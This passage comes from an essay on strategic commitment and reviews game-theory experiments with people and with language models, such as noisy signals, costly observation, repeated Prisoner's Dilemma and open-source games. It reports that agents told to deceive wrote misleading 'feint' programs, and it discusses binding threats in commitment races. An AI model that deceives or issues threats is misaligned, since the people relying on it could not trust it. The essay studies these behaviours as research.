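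When the prompt described how deeply the opponents reasoned, the models could often reason one step further, even when this took ten steps. Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro chose exactly the right number between 71% and 93% of the time, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so only 41% to 54% of the time, but its choice was within one level of the right one at least 91% of the time. It usually computed each best response correctly but stopped one step too early.

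This is much better evidence of what a model can do than an ordinary guessing game, because the model doesn't have to estimate how many steps ahead its opponents reason. It also shows why a low level in an ordinary game is weak evidence of inability. These are the newest models in any study discussed here, but developers have released stronger ones since the paper appeared in August 2026, so the limits Zhang and Sarkar found may already be out of date.

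Knowing how deeply an opponent reasons is a substantial advantage, however. In two of the four games, every model's accuracy fell below 20% when the models had to work out how deeply the opponent reasoned from its past moves.

### Wording and recording errors

Tests that use new games can still have problems. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) rechecked their earlier results from 1,855 games among seven models and withdrew several of those results. They had limited each response to 1,024 tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5-mini often used all of these on hidden reasoning and returned no answer, and the software recorded a default move without flagging it. In a bluffing game, this happened on 1,274 of Kimi K2 Thinking's 1,280 turns and 1,101 of GPT-5-mini's.

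These errors could make a model look better or worse than it was. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the default was to defect, so Kimi K2 appeared hostile. In an auction the default was the equilibrium bid, so the same model appeared a near-perfect strategist when it had mostly not answered.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun also tested how much wording matters by describing the rules and payoffs of their bluffing game in three ways. In the game, each player gets a secret number from 1 to 6 and claims to have that number or a higher one, and the opponent can challenge the claim. With the original description, GPT-4o-mini bluffed on 8% of the turns when it had a low number. With two plainer descriptions, it bluffed on 65% and 67% of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed on about 59% of such turns under all three descriptions. Only the original description used the word "bluff", but the plainer ones also displayed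 the range of allowed claims differently, so it is unclear which change affected GPT-4o-mini.

Jia and colleagues found that GPT-4o showed stronger strategic reasoning when prompted with female traits than with male ones. A reasoning level measured with one prompt may therefore not carry over to another, even in the same game.

### What a level can predict about commitments

In all of these measurements, the player has to predict what others will do, whereas replying to a visible commitment takes only one step of reasoning. A low level in the guessing game therefore gives little reason to think that Bob would drive into a car with no steering wheel.

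Comprehension checks are more relevant here than estimated levels of reasoning. Before each game, Kader and Lee told the models what the other players had chosen and asked for the best reply. All six models answered correctly for the 11–20 game and the ordinary guessing game. But GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash got nearly every question wrong for the two-player guessing game, so Kader and Lee did not run that game with them. GPT-4 had reasoned an estimated 2.39 steps in the ordinary guessing game, but this did not guarantee that it could respond to a known action in another game. The failure probably reflects a problem with arithmetic more than with strategy, and comparing −1 with −10 in Chicken is much easier.

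Teo also measured how strongly models respond to what others do. When told the other players' average contribution in the public goods game, the largest Qwen model raised its own contribution by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token in that average, much as people do. The 1.5-billion-parameter model raised its own by only 0.12 to 0.23 tokens. Smaller models therefore responded less to information stated in the prompt. This does not measure yielding, though, because a player earns the most by contributing nothing, whatever the others do.

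Levels should be more useful for predicting who will *make* a commitment, since in the basic version of Chicken, Alice has a reason to lock in only if she reasons at level 3 or above. But at most a tenth of people in Nagel's game reasoned at level 3 or above. In the 11–20 game, 32% chose the level-3 request, and this fell to 10% when one rule changed. We have no good way to tell which of these figures would apply to Chicken.

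These games also do not test whether a player would notice a commitment or believe it, because the instructions state everything that matters and the player has no reason to doubt them.

A result from Zhang and Sarkar suggests how a player could recognise a commitment and still respond badly. In some of their trials the opponent was level 0, so the models needed only a single best response. When the models had to learn the opponent's level from its past moves, they usually described correctly what it would do, but then reasoned several steps too far and chose the wrong number. A locked-in driver is a similar opponent, because her choice no longer depends on what she expects from Bob. Bob could see that she will go straight, but keep reasoning about what she expects him to do and decide not to swerve.

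## Do rivals look when a commitment is hard or costly to see?

In the level-k predictions above, Bob either sees clearly that Alice has locked in or pays no attention. Many commitments fall in between. Bob might only glimpse her car from a distance, or he might have to slow down to get a proper look. Economists studied the first case in the 1990s and the second in the 2000s, and found that a fully rational Bob may ignore a commitment even when he could see it almost perfectly or check it with very little effort.

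### Signals that are sometimes wrong

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this with a game in which Alice moves first and is either bold or modest, and Bob then gives way or stands firm. The payoffs resemble those of two competing firms, where being bold means producing a lot. They are in German marks, with Alice's first:

| | Bob gives way | Bob stands firm |
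|---|---|---|
| **Alice is bold** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Alice is modest** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If Bob can't see Alice's move, she is modest, because that earns her 1.60 more than being bold, whatever he does. He therefore stands firm, and she gets 3.20. If he can see her move, he gives way when she is bold and stands firm when she is modest, so she is bold and gets 4.80. Her first-mover advantage is therefore 1.60.

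Now suppose Bob sees only a signal of Alice's move, which is wrong one time in a hundred. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, showed that even this much noise eliminates the first-mover advantage, as long as neither player randomises. If Bob is certain that Alice will be bold, he takes a "modest" signal for an error and gives way regardless. Alice would then choose to be modest and get 6.40, so Bob's belief would be wrong. If Bob is certain that she will be modest, he takes a "bold" signal for an error and stands firm. Alice would then get 1.60 from being bold and 3.20 from being modest, so she is modest, as he expected. This is the only equilibrium without randomising (in pure strategies), and Alice does no better in it than if Bob saw no signal.

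Bob follows Bayes' rule here, but he starts out certain. Let *p* be the probability he gives to Alice being bold before he sees the signal, and let *ε* be the signal's error rate. After a "bold" signal, the probability that she really was bold is *p*(1 − *ε*) / [*p*(1 − *ε*) + (1 − *p*)*ε*]. In this game he does better by giving way if this probability is above 1/2, which happens when *p* > *ε*. After a "modest" signal, he should stand firm unless *p* > 1 − *ε*. He should therefore follow the signal unless he trusts his own prediction more than the signal. With a 1% error rate, he must be over 99% sure of his prediction to ignore the signal. In a pure-strategy equilibrium he is 100% sure by definition, so he ignores it.

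Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on ruling out randomisation. If Alice sometimes varies her move, Bob can learn from the signal. With a 10% error rate, there is an equilibrium in which she is bold 90% of the time. Bob always gives way after a "bold" signal. After a "modest" signal, a bold Alice with a wrong signal is as likely as a modest Alice with a right one, so Bob has no preference and gives way 37.5% of the time. Alice then earns 4.60 on average from either move, nearly the full 4.80. Van Damme and Hurkens showed that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the original outcome when the noise is small.

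This game also has a second mixed equilibrium, in which Alice is rarely bold and gains little, so theorists disagree about which equilibrium players would reach. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a theory that selects the equilibrium where Alice keeps her advantage. But Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, cite work by Oechssler and Schlag in which almost every process of learning or evolution led to the outcome with no advantage. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended the defence of commitment to games with many players. They found that, for almost all payoffs, at least one outcome of the noiseless game approximately survives when a little noise is added.

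Noise undermines commitment less in Chicken. Bagwell proved that a noisy signal leaves the same pure-strategy equilibria as no signal, and Chicken without a signal has two, one in which Alice goes straight and Bob swerves and one in which they do the reverse. Alice can therefore still win, but committing no longer guarantees it. If Bob is certain that Alice will swerve, he can dismiss a glimpse of her missing steering wheel as an error, and if she knows this, she does better to swerve.

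Bob would need to be extremely confident, though, because a crash is so bad for him. With the payoffs used earlier, he should swerve if he thinks there is more than a 10% chance that Alice will go straight. If his glimpse is right 90% of the time, he should ignore it only if he previously put that chance below about 1.2%.

### Paying to look

Felix Várdy studied a different obstacle in 2004. In his model, as Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer describe it, Bob can see Alice's move perfectly, but only if he pays. In a pure-strategy equilibrium he never pays, however low the price, because he already knows what she will do, not because staying uninformed would give him an advantage. Alice knows that he won't look, so she chooses as if they were moving at the same time and loses the advantage of moving first.

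Randomising can again help Alice. Suppose that looking costs Bob 0.08 marks in the game above, and that Alice is bold 95% of the time. If Bob doesn't look, he gives way. Looking would gain him 1.60 on the 5% of occasions when she is modest, an average of 0.08, which is exactly what looking costs. He is therefore willing to look half the time. Alice gets 4.80 from being bold. If she is modest, she gets 3.20 when he looks and 6.40 when he doesn't, which also averages 4.80, so she keeps her whole advantage even though he looks only half the time.

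Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, found that this rescue fails in many contests where players can choose any level of effort. Suppose Alice and Bob lobby for opposite decisions, worth 300 to her and 200 to him, and each one's chance of winning equals their share of total spending. If they spend at the same time, she spends 72, he spends 48, and her expected profit is 108. If she goes first and he sees her spending for free, she spends 112.5. This discourages him, so he spends only 37.5, and her expected profit rises to 112.5.

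If Bob has to pay anything to see what Alice has spent, her commitment no longer works. If he were sure that she had spent 112.5, he would spend 37.5 without paying to look. But if he isn't looking, she does better by spending only about 69. The only stable outcome is the original one, in which Alice spends 72 and Bob spends 48. Alice can't give Bob a reason to look by randomising, because whatever she expects him to do, exactly one level of spending is best for her. She would therefore choose that level, and he could work it out without looking.

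Morgan and Várdy also let the players choose when to act and got the same result. They note that economists often justify simultaneous-move models by assuming that everyone will race to move first. When looking is costly, nobody gains from moving first. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Várdy, 2013) extends the result to standard models of firms that compete on quantity or price.

When luck affects what the first player's effort achieves, even slightly, the second player can again have a reason to look. In what Morgan and Várdy call a tournament, the second player can pay to see the result of that effort. A long jumper, for example, may know exactly how hard her rival tried but not how far he jumped, so she has a reason to find out. If the price is low enough, the first player's advantage survives completely.

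Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer argue that some uncertainty of this kind is almost always present. Bob will choose not to look only if he is certain what Alice will do, and in practice he will have some doubt about her preferences, beliefs or rationality. Their paper shows that private information about Alice's payoffs can make looking worthwhile even when nobody randomises. It concludes that the results on the fragility of commitment are not robust.

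I think this is right about zero doubt, but a small doubt justifies only a small effort to look. In Chicken, let *p* now be Bob's probability that Alice has locked in "straight", and suppose that she otherwise swerves. If *p* is below 1/10, Bob would go straight without looking, and a look is worth 9*p* to him because it can save him from a crash. If *p* is above 1/10, he would swerve without looking, and a look is worth 1 − *p* because it may show him that he can safely go straight. A look is therefore worth 0.09 at *p* = 0.01 and 0.9 at *p* = 0.1. Even a 1% doubt is worth some effort to resolve when the alternative is a crash, but Bob has little reason to look if he puts the chance at one in a million.

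### What people do with imperfect signals

Huck and Müller ran their game in Berlin with economics students who knew something about equilibrium and reasoning backwards from the end of a game. Each student kept the same role and met a new opponent every round. In the noisy versions, the first mover hid her choice in an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips to determine whether the signal written on the outside would be correct. The second mover chose a move before opening the envelope. The students saw only neutral labels for the moves.

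| Signal error rate | Rounds | Bold first movers, first round | Bold first movers, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 5 | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% | 5 | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10% | 10 | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

In the first round with 10% errors, most first movers were modest, somewhat as Bagwell predicts. But they became bolder with experience, because the second movers didn't behave as the prediction requires. Across the noisy sessions, second movers saw a "bold" signal 212 times and stood firm only 16 times (7.5%). When the signal was always right, they stood firm against a bold move 10.4% of the time, so the signal influenced them about as much with errors as without.

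The small decline in boldness when there was no noise probably had nothing to do with commitment. Huck and Müller thought the students had understood the game by the second round and then grown bored, so some tried the other move for a change.

These results clearly contradict Bagwell's prediction for experienced players, but they don't show that people play van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium. The first movers' final choices were statistically compatible with it, in samples of 20 and 11. The equilibrium's more distinctive prediction is that second movers will often give way after a "modest" signal too, but there were too few such signals to test this well. Huck and Müller's simpler explanation is that second movers mostly took the signal to be the move and replied to it, and first movers learned to expect this.

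The students also received the signal for free and could hardly miss it, so the experiment shows that people trust an imperfect signal but not that they would look for one. John Morgan and Várdy tested whether people would look in 2004 by making second movers pay to see the first move. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report that commitment kept its value when looking was cheap and lost it when looking was expensive. We should expect roughly this from people who are unsure what the first mover did. In Huck and Müller's game, for example, a look is never worth more than 0.80 marks to Bob, so he shouldn't pay more than that whatever he believes.

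Güth, Müller and Spiegel (2006), in *Noisy leadership*, studied a third obstacle, in which the second mover sees the first move perfectly with some probability and otherwise sees nothing. Unlike with a noisy signal, Bob can't dismiss what he sees as an error, and unlike with a price, he doesn't choose whether to look. In theory, this obstacle weakens commitment much less than the other two. With Huck and Müller's payoffs, Alice should be bold if Bob will see her move more than half the time.

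First movers' gain was smaller than predicted and grew only weakly with the probability that second movers would see their move. This doesn't seem to be because second movers failed to notice the move, since those who saw it hardly ever reacted too little. If anything, they produced slightly more than their best reply, which the experimenters interpret as punishment for taking advantage of going first. Those who didn't see the first move tried to predict the first mover's output and replied well to their prediction.

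The size of the game may matter too. Hildenbrand (2010) points out in *Cournot or Stackelberg competition* that players in the noisy experiments with two options each did almost exactly what the theory of first-mover advantage predicts, while *Noisy leadership* gave each player 20 options. In *Noisy leadership*, first movers produced less than predicted and second movers more, but this also happened in earlier market experiments with perfect visibility. The weaker advantage in the larger game is therefore poor evidence that a lack of visibility weakens commitment.

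### Why mistakes can restore commitment

*The Fragility of Commitment* reports that even a small cost of looking destroys the value of commitment if players are perfectly rational, but that commitment regains its value if they make certain kinds of mistakes. It models these mistakes as quantal response, in which a player usually chooses the better action but sometimes chooses a worse one, and makes a mistake less often when it would lose her more. In the most common version, the probability of choosing an action is proportional to *e* raised to the power *λu*, where *u* is the action's expected payoff and *λ* measures precision. At *λ* = 0 the player picks at random, and as *λ* grows she approaches a perfect best response. In a quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, players also have correct beliefs about how often others make mistakes.

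The same mechanism works with noisy signals, as an example with Huck and Müller's payoffs shows. Take a 1% error rate and *λ* = 2, so that each extra mark multiplies the odds of choosing an action by about 7. Suppose Alice expects Bob to ignore the signal. She would earn 1.60 marks less by being bold, so she does it only by mistake, about 4% of the time. But these mistakes are more common than signal errors. When Bob sees "bold", there is about an 80% chance that she really was bold, so he does better by giving way and usually will. Once Alice expects this, she has a good reason to be bold on purpose. In equilibrium, she is bold about 92% of the time, and Bob gives way after about 96% of "bold" signals. At this level of precision, there is no equilibrium in which he ignores the signal.

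At *λ* = 5, Alice makes far fewer mistakes. If she expects Bob to ignore the signal, she is bold by mistake only about once in 3,000 games. The signal is wrong once in 100, so when Bob sees "bold", there is about a 97% chance that it is a false alarm. The equilibrium in which he ignores the signal therefore exists again, alongside one in which Alice is usually bold. That first equilibrium depends on whether Alice is bold by mistake more often than the signal is wrong.

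The result is much the same when Bob must pay to see Alice's move. If Alice sometimes makes mistakes, Bob can learn something by looking, and he will usually pay if the price is low enough. He will also sometimes look by mistake when it isn't worth the price. Because Bob may look in either case, Alice has a reason to choose a move that will influence him.

Quantal response differs from shallow reasoning. Players in a quantal response equilibrium make errors when they choose, but they know exactly how likely the others are to make errors too. The Berlin students may have behaved similarly without that understanding, just by believing what was written on the envelope. Some evidence from the action commitment game, in which firms choose whether to produce early or wait, suggests that noisy choice and limited depth of reasoning both matter. Santos-Pinto (2022) found that a cognitive hierarchy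 with quantal responses fitted the experimental data better than a model with noise but no limit on depth of reasoning.

Shallow reasoning alone can either help or harm recognition. A level-1 Bob thinks Alice picks at random, so he has no confident prediction that would make him doubt the signal, and he follows it. A level-2 Bob may ignore the signal, as Bagwell's perfect reasoner does. In Chicken, he is certain that Alice will swerve, so if he only glimpses that her steering wheel is gone, he can assume that bad light misled him and keep driving straight. Unlike the perfect reasoner, he may be wrong about Alice, in which case they crash.

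The earlier result that Bob swerves at every level from 1 upwards therefore depends on his seeing Alice's commitment clearly. If he sees it poorly, his choice also depends on how much doubt his model of Alice leaves him. In the cognitive hierarchy, a level-2 Bob allows that some rivals choose at random, which is usually enough for him to take a fairly reliable glimpse seriously.

None of the language-model experiments described so far let a model choose whether to inspect a rival's commitment. In Jia and colleagues' sequential games, the second player saw the first player's move, and Kader and Lee's comprehension checks put the other players' choices in the prompt. An experimenter could adapt Várdy's game by giving a model a tool that reveals the rival's move for a fee, then varying the fee and how often the rival does something unexpected. A model that paid more often when rivals were less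 predictable would be looking to gain information. A model that never paid might be unresponsive to its rival, or it may have learned from economics papers that it doesn't need to look. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenter would also have to ask it to predict the rival's move.

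## Can agents work out a commitment that nobody announces?

Alice may have committed herself long before she meets Bob, leaving nothing for him to see when they meet. He could still find out by studying how she behaved in earlier encounters or, if she is a computer program, by reading her code.

A single action can be enough to reveal a simple commitment. Suppose Bob thinks that 1% of drivers are locked into going straight and that the rest go straight 5% of the time. He puts the chance that Alice will go straight at about 6%, which is below the 10% at which he should swerve. If he learns that she went straight in her last encounter, Bayes' rule raises his probability that she is locked in to about 17%, and the chance that she will go straight again to about 21%, so he should swerve. One observation is enough in this example because drivers who are free to choose rarely go straight. It would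 tell him much less if free drivers often went straight to look committed.

### Stubborn opponents in bargaining

People do imitate committed rivals in this way. Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, had people bargain in a laboratory where some opponents were programmed to be stubborn. The experiment follows a model that Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul published in 2000, in which two players each demand a share of a sum of money. If the demands add up to more than the sum, each player waits for the other to give in, and waiting is costly. A few stubborn players never accept less than they first demanded. Everyone knows that such players exist, but nobody can tell by looking who they are.

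An ordinary player learns about her opponent by waiting. Suppose one opponent in ten is obstinate, and an ordinary opponent has a 20% chance of giving in each period. After ten periods without a concession, the probability that the opponent is obstinate has risen from 10% to about 51%. But this gives ordinary players a reason to make the obstinate demand themselves and hold out for a while. If they all held out as long as the obstinate players do, waiting would leave the probability at 10%.

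Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer found that their subjects copied the programmed players' demands, as the theory predicts. Some subjects instead opened with a demand low enough to be compatible with the stubborn one. Overall, people made aggressive demands more often and stayed in conflict longer than the theory predicts. The subjects evidently understood that looking committed can be an advantage. Their imitation also made it harder for others to detect the players who really were committed, so conflicts may have lasted longer partly because people suspected, often rightly, that a stubborn opponent was pretending.

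### Fixed strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The closest test of whether a language model can spot an unannounced commitment uses the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) reports 250 games of 30 rounds played by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. In each game, the opponent followed one of five fixed strategies. The model saw the payoffs and the last ten rounds, but the prompt did not reveal the opponent's strategy or the name of the game.

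The researchers tracked the model's guesses by cutting off its reasoning after each sentence, asking it a multiple-choice question about who the opponent was, and recording the probability it gave each answer. The table shows how far through its reasoning the model typically was when these probabilities settled.

| Opponent's strategy | Point at which the model's guess settled |
|---|---|
| Always defect | 29% |
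| Always cooperate | 40% |
| Choose at random | 67% |
| Cooperate until the model defects once, then always defect ("grim trigger") | 82% |
| Cooperate first, then copy the model's last move ("tit-for-tat") | 88% |

The model was good at recognising the two opponents that did the same thing whatever it played, which are the nearest equivalents of a driver with no steering wheel. It was much worse at recognising grim trigger and tit-for-tat, whose moves depend on what the model does. It misidentified tit-for-tat in almost half of the rounds. In 94.6% of those cases, it had reached the right answer earlier in its reasoning and then abandoned it.

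Some of these mistakes were unavoidable, because after ten rounds of mutual defection, tit-for-tat looks exactly like an opponent that always defects. As mutual defections filled the visible history, the model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for an unconditional defector and kept defecting, which produced more misleading evidence. Grim trigger is even harder to recognise, because until someone defects against it, its record is identical to that of a player who always cooperates. A binding threat to retaliate may therefore leave no trace in an agent's past behaviour until somebody triggers it, and grim trigger's punishment is then permanent.

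The model could also play well without understanding its opponent. Against the random opponent, it had correctly identified the opponent by the end of its reasoning only about a quarter of the time, but it gave the best move a probability of 87% on average. The best reply to a random player is to defect, which the model tended to do whenever it was unsure.

### Hide-and-seek against a rival that learns

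In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) designed an experiment to separate good play from understanding. In their version of hide-and-seek, two players each choose one of two options at the same time. The seeker wins a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ, and the hider's payoffs are the reverse. The main live tests consist of 20 matches of 50 rounds.

The most important opponents are programs with known rules for forming beliefs. The simplest, ToM0, estimates how often the language model picks each option and responds to that. ToM1 treats the model as a ToM0 learner, and ToM2 allows that it may be either a ToM0 or a ToM1 learner. Other opponents follow cruder rules, such as repeating a choice after a win and switching after a loss. All of them are bound to their rules, but their moves change with the history of play, so they are harder to work out than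 a driver who always goes straight.

Because the opponents are programs, Xie and colleagues know exactly how likely each one is to pick either option in the next round, and what the belief-forming ones expect the language model to do. They can therefore score the model separately on payoff (how many points it wins), prediction (how accurately it forecasts the opponent's next move) and belief tracking (how accurately it reports what the opponent expects the model to do). They measured payoff in live play, and prediction and belief tracking mostly on recorded matches, where the model's answers could not change what happened next.

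Payoff can be high even when the other two are poor. If the opponent has a 55% chance of picking the left option, a seeker who estimates 95% makes the same choice as one who estimates 55%. Xie and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples of good moves. It then won more points against ToM2 in both roles, but its reports of the opponents' beliefs were still less accurate than guessing 50% every time.

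GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, had similar trouble. In one test it saw only the history of 24 recorded matches of ten rounds, without being told what kind of opponent it was watching. Its reports of the opponent's beliefs had an average squared error of 0.027 (a typical error of about 16 percentage points), against 0.013 (about 11 points) for always guessing 50%. The constant guess did well because these opponents were seldom very sure what the other player would do. Reports that rose and fell with the opponent's actual beliefs could still have a larger error than the constant guess if they swung too far.

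Asking GPT-5.4 to report the opponent's belief as well as its next move did not clearly improve its forecasts of that move either. The squared error fell from 0.064 to 0.059, a difference that chance could easily explain. A small predictor that Xie and colleagues had trained on other matches achieved an error of 0.019 using the same histories. The histories seem to have contained information that GPT-5.4 failed to extract, although the predictor had the advantage of training on these opponents.

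GPT-5.4 did much better when Xie and colleagues told it what the opponent believed. Across 54 decisions from six recorded matches, it chose the best action 36 times (66.7%) when it relied on its own estimate of the opponent's belief and 52 times (96.3%) when they supplied the true belief. Its choices were much worse with beliefs taken from other matches than with the true ones, so the model was using the content of the belief and not just benefiting from having a number in the prompt.

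Telling the model what its opponent expects makes the problem far easier, however. If a hider expects the model to go left, the hider will go right, so the model should go right to find it. If a seeker expects the model to go left, the seeker will go left, so the model should go right to avoid it. In both roles, the model only has to do the opposite of what the opponent expects. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a rule like this could explain the improvement without any deeper understanding of the opponent.

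GPT-5.4 could also carry out the opponents' calculations. Given the exact rules and its previous answers, it computed the probability of the next move almost perfectly in 52 of 54 rounds. It struggled instead to work out from ten rounds of moves which rules applied and what they implied. This was a short record of a single game with two options, so the result may not hold for longer records or other games.

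### People and models against the same opponents

Language models look considerably better at this in a larger comparison. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested 251 people and 2,099 runs of language models in two repeated games for *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*. Mentalization here means using theory of mind to guide one's own choices.

People and GPT-5 played rock-paper-scissors in blocks of 40 rounds against programs that reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2. People scored slightly worse as the opponents became more sophisticated, while GPT-5 scored better. Sohail and colleagues used each player's choices to estimate how deeply that player thought the opponent was reasoning. By this measure, GPT-5 adapted correctly to all three opponents. People adapted clearly to the level-0 opponent, partly to the level-1 opponent, and not to the level-2 opponent.

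The two studies measured different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict the poor belief reports in hide-and-seek. GPT-5 never stated a belief in rock-paper-scissors. Sohail and colleagues inferred its beliefs by fitting a mathematical model of a reasoning player to its moves, which shows that it played *as if* it held them. The analysis left out almost half of the rounds because they indicated no clear belief. Players who adapted correctly more often did not score significantly higher. The score is firmer evidence, since GPT-5 beat the level-2 opponent without being told how that opponent reasoned, and had 40 rounds to learn.

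The comparison with people also favours the models somewhat, because GPT-5 had the last ten rounds in its prompt and no time limit, whereas people had to remember the history and choose within three seconds. In the other game, where an employee decides whether to work or shirk and an employer decides whether to inspect, GPT-5 and people earned about the same.

The second game also shows that a model can fail to respond to its rival even when it is able to. With an ordinary prompt, DeepSeek's chat model worked in only 1.4% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 4.8%, and both shirked almost regardless of what the employer did. When Sohail and colleagues asked each model to predict the employer's move before choosing, the two models worked in 40% and 47% of rounds, and GPT-4.1's average payoff rose from 18.5 to 27.8 cents a round, about what people earned. Both models could already see the employer's past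 moves with the ordinary prompt, but apparently made little use of them until they were asked for a prediction.

Yet the same instruction raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's payoff from 14.2 to 22.4 cents, even though most of its predictions were wrong. It probably gained by becoming less rigid, since an employer that adapts can easily exploit someone who always shirks. This is another case where an agent played better without necessarily understanding its opponent better.

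### Reading a rival's code

Bob would not need a history of Alice's behaviour if he could read the program that decides for her. In an open-source game, each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code as input and then chooses the player's move. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by replacing only their own program.

The simplest commitment in such a game is a program that ignores its input and always returns the same move. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) calls this a constant program, and notes that any pair of moves that forms a pure Nash equilibrium in the original game remains an equilibrium when constant programs play them. In Chicken, Alice could submit a program that always goes straight, and Bob one that always swerves. Bob could also submit a program that reads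 hers and swerves only if hers is certain to go straight. Alice would not have to announce her commitment, because it would be visible in her code.

Code can also contain conditional commitments. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes FairBot, a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. If there were a proof that both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. The two programs can therefore prove that they will both cooperate.

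An agent cannot always learn what another will do by reading its code. Lin and colleagues note that, by Rice's theorem, no procedure can determine how every possible program will behave. They also point out that a neural network's parameters are practically unreadable to another agent. This is a serious restriction, because most of what determines a language model's behaviour is in its parameters. Bob can inspect a short program that Alice has written to act for her, but he cannot inspect Alice herself this way if she is a language model.

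Language models can read short programs fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, collected 239 programs that people had written to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They showed models the code of each program and asked whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They then ran the programs to check the answers.

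A name like "TitForTat" reveals a program's strategy, so a second version of the test removed comments and masked the strategy names. A third version also replaced the names of variables and functions with meaningless strings. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time with the original code, 88.0% with the names masked and 84.2% with the code fully obscured, so it must have been following the programs' logic to a large extent. Models in general were less accurate on programs that make some of their choices at random.

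But Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked a narrower question than the one Bob faces. A program that always cooperates, tit-for-tat and grim trigger all cooperate for ten rounds with someone who never defects, so the correct answer is "yes" for all three. To distinguish an unconditional commitment from a threat, Bob would need to know how a program reacts when he defects. A model could score well on this test without being able to make that distinction. On the other hand, a constant program is about the easiest kind to understand, and models newer than o4-mini would probably make fewer mistakes.

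### What agents did with the code they read

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. The programs played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a game in which two players collect coins on a grid and can take coins that belong to the other. Each run had ten stages, and in each stage the agents wrote new programs after seeing each other's previous programs and the results so far. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and some to deceive where it helped.

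GPT-4o then judged how each new program related to the opponent's previous one. From the second stage on, it classified only 9.9% of new programs as independent of what the opponent had done. Agents told to avoid exploitation mostly wrote defences against the opponent's program, and sometimes copied parts of it. Agents told to deceive tried hardest to exploit weaknesses, and they were the only ones that often wrote feints, programs designed mainly to mislead the opponent. They still did not do much better than their opponents.

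The programs analysed the opponent's code most in the first stage, and later relied mainly on the moves in the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents moved towards simple forms of tit-for-tat, which do not need to read the opponent's code. Relying on moves was reasonable in games of ten rounds, because a program that watches them can soon detect a change in the opponent's strategy. It would be dangerous in a single game of Chicken. If Alice replaced her usual program with one that always goes straight, Bob would know only her previous program when he wrote his own, so his program would have to read the new one before choosing. If it relied on past moves instead, it would detect the change only after the two had crashed.

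### The gap between using information and finding it

The hide-and-seek results suggest that language models can use information about a rival more easily than they can infer it. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern after Xie and colleagues trained it to predict opponents' moves. Its squared error was 0.012 when the prompt described the opponent's type and settings, and 0.052 when the model had only the history. After further training in which half the examples lacked the description, its error on history alone was about a third lower than after the same amount of training on examples that all included it. This suggests that part of the gap comes from training rather than a fixed limit, though the extra training worsened predictions about the simplest learning opponent.

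Agents may also fail to use information they have. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied three open models, with 20 to 70 billion parameters, as they played repeated two-option games against an opponent that chose each option with a fixed probability. They trained simple statistical tools to estimate this probability from each model's internal activity, and the estimates were more accurate than the models' own answers when asked. A poor report therefore does not prove that a model has failed to pick up the relevant information. GPT-5.4 may likewise have registered more about its opponents than it reported, but outside researchers cannot inspect its internal activity to check.

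Across the games that Sobotka and colleagues studied, the models would have earned more in about 95% of cases if they had played the best reply to the beliefs decoded from their internal activity. Writing those beliefs into the prompt had a stronger effect on the models' moves but did not consistently raise their payoffs. These models therefore had trouble choosing the best reply to their beliefs, which GPT-5.4 did well. For the fixed opponent, there is only weak evidence that the models inferred anything sophisticated, because a simple tool that used only the visible history estimated the opponent's strategy almost as accurately. The models may have done little more than count past moves, although counting is all Bob needs to recognise a rival who always goes straight.

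None of these tasks is a commitment race. In the hide-and-seek and Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, the language models faced opponents whose rules were fixed before play began, and the models had no way to bind themselves first. In the open-source games, both agents submitted their programs at the same time. The bargaining experiment comes closest, because subjects gained by appearing committed, but they remained free to give in.

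The players in these tasks also had far more evidence than agents in a race might have. They had repeated play, readable code or both. In a race, the commitments that matter most may be made once, by agents that have never met, and may be threats that nobody has yet triggered. An agent that has committed itself therefore has a strong reason to tell its rivals, if they will believe it, instead of waiting for them to work it out.

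## When is an announced commitment believed?

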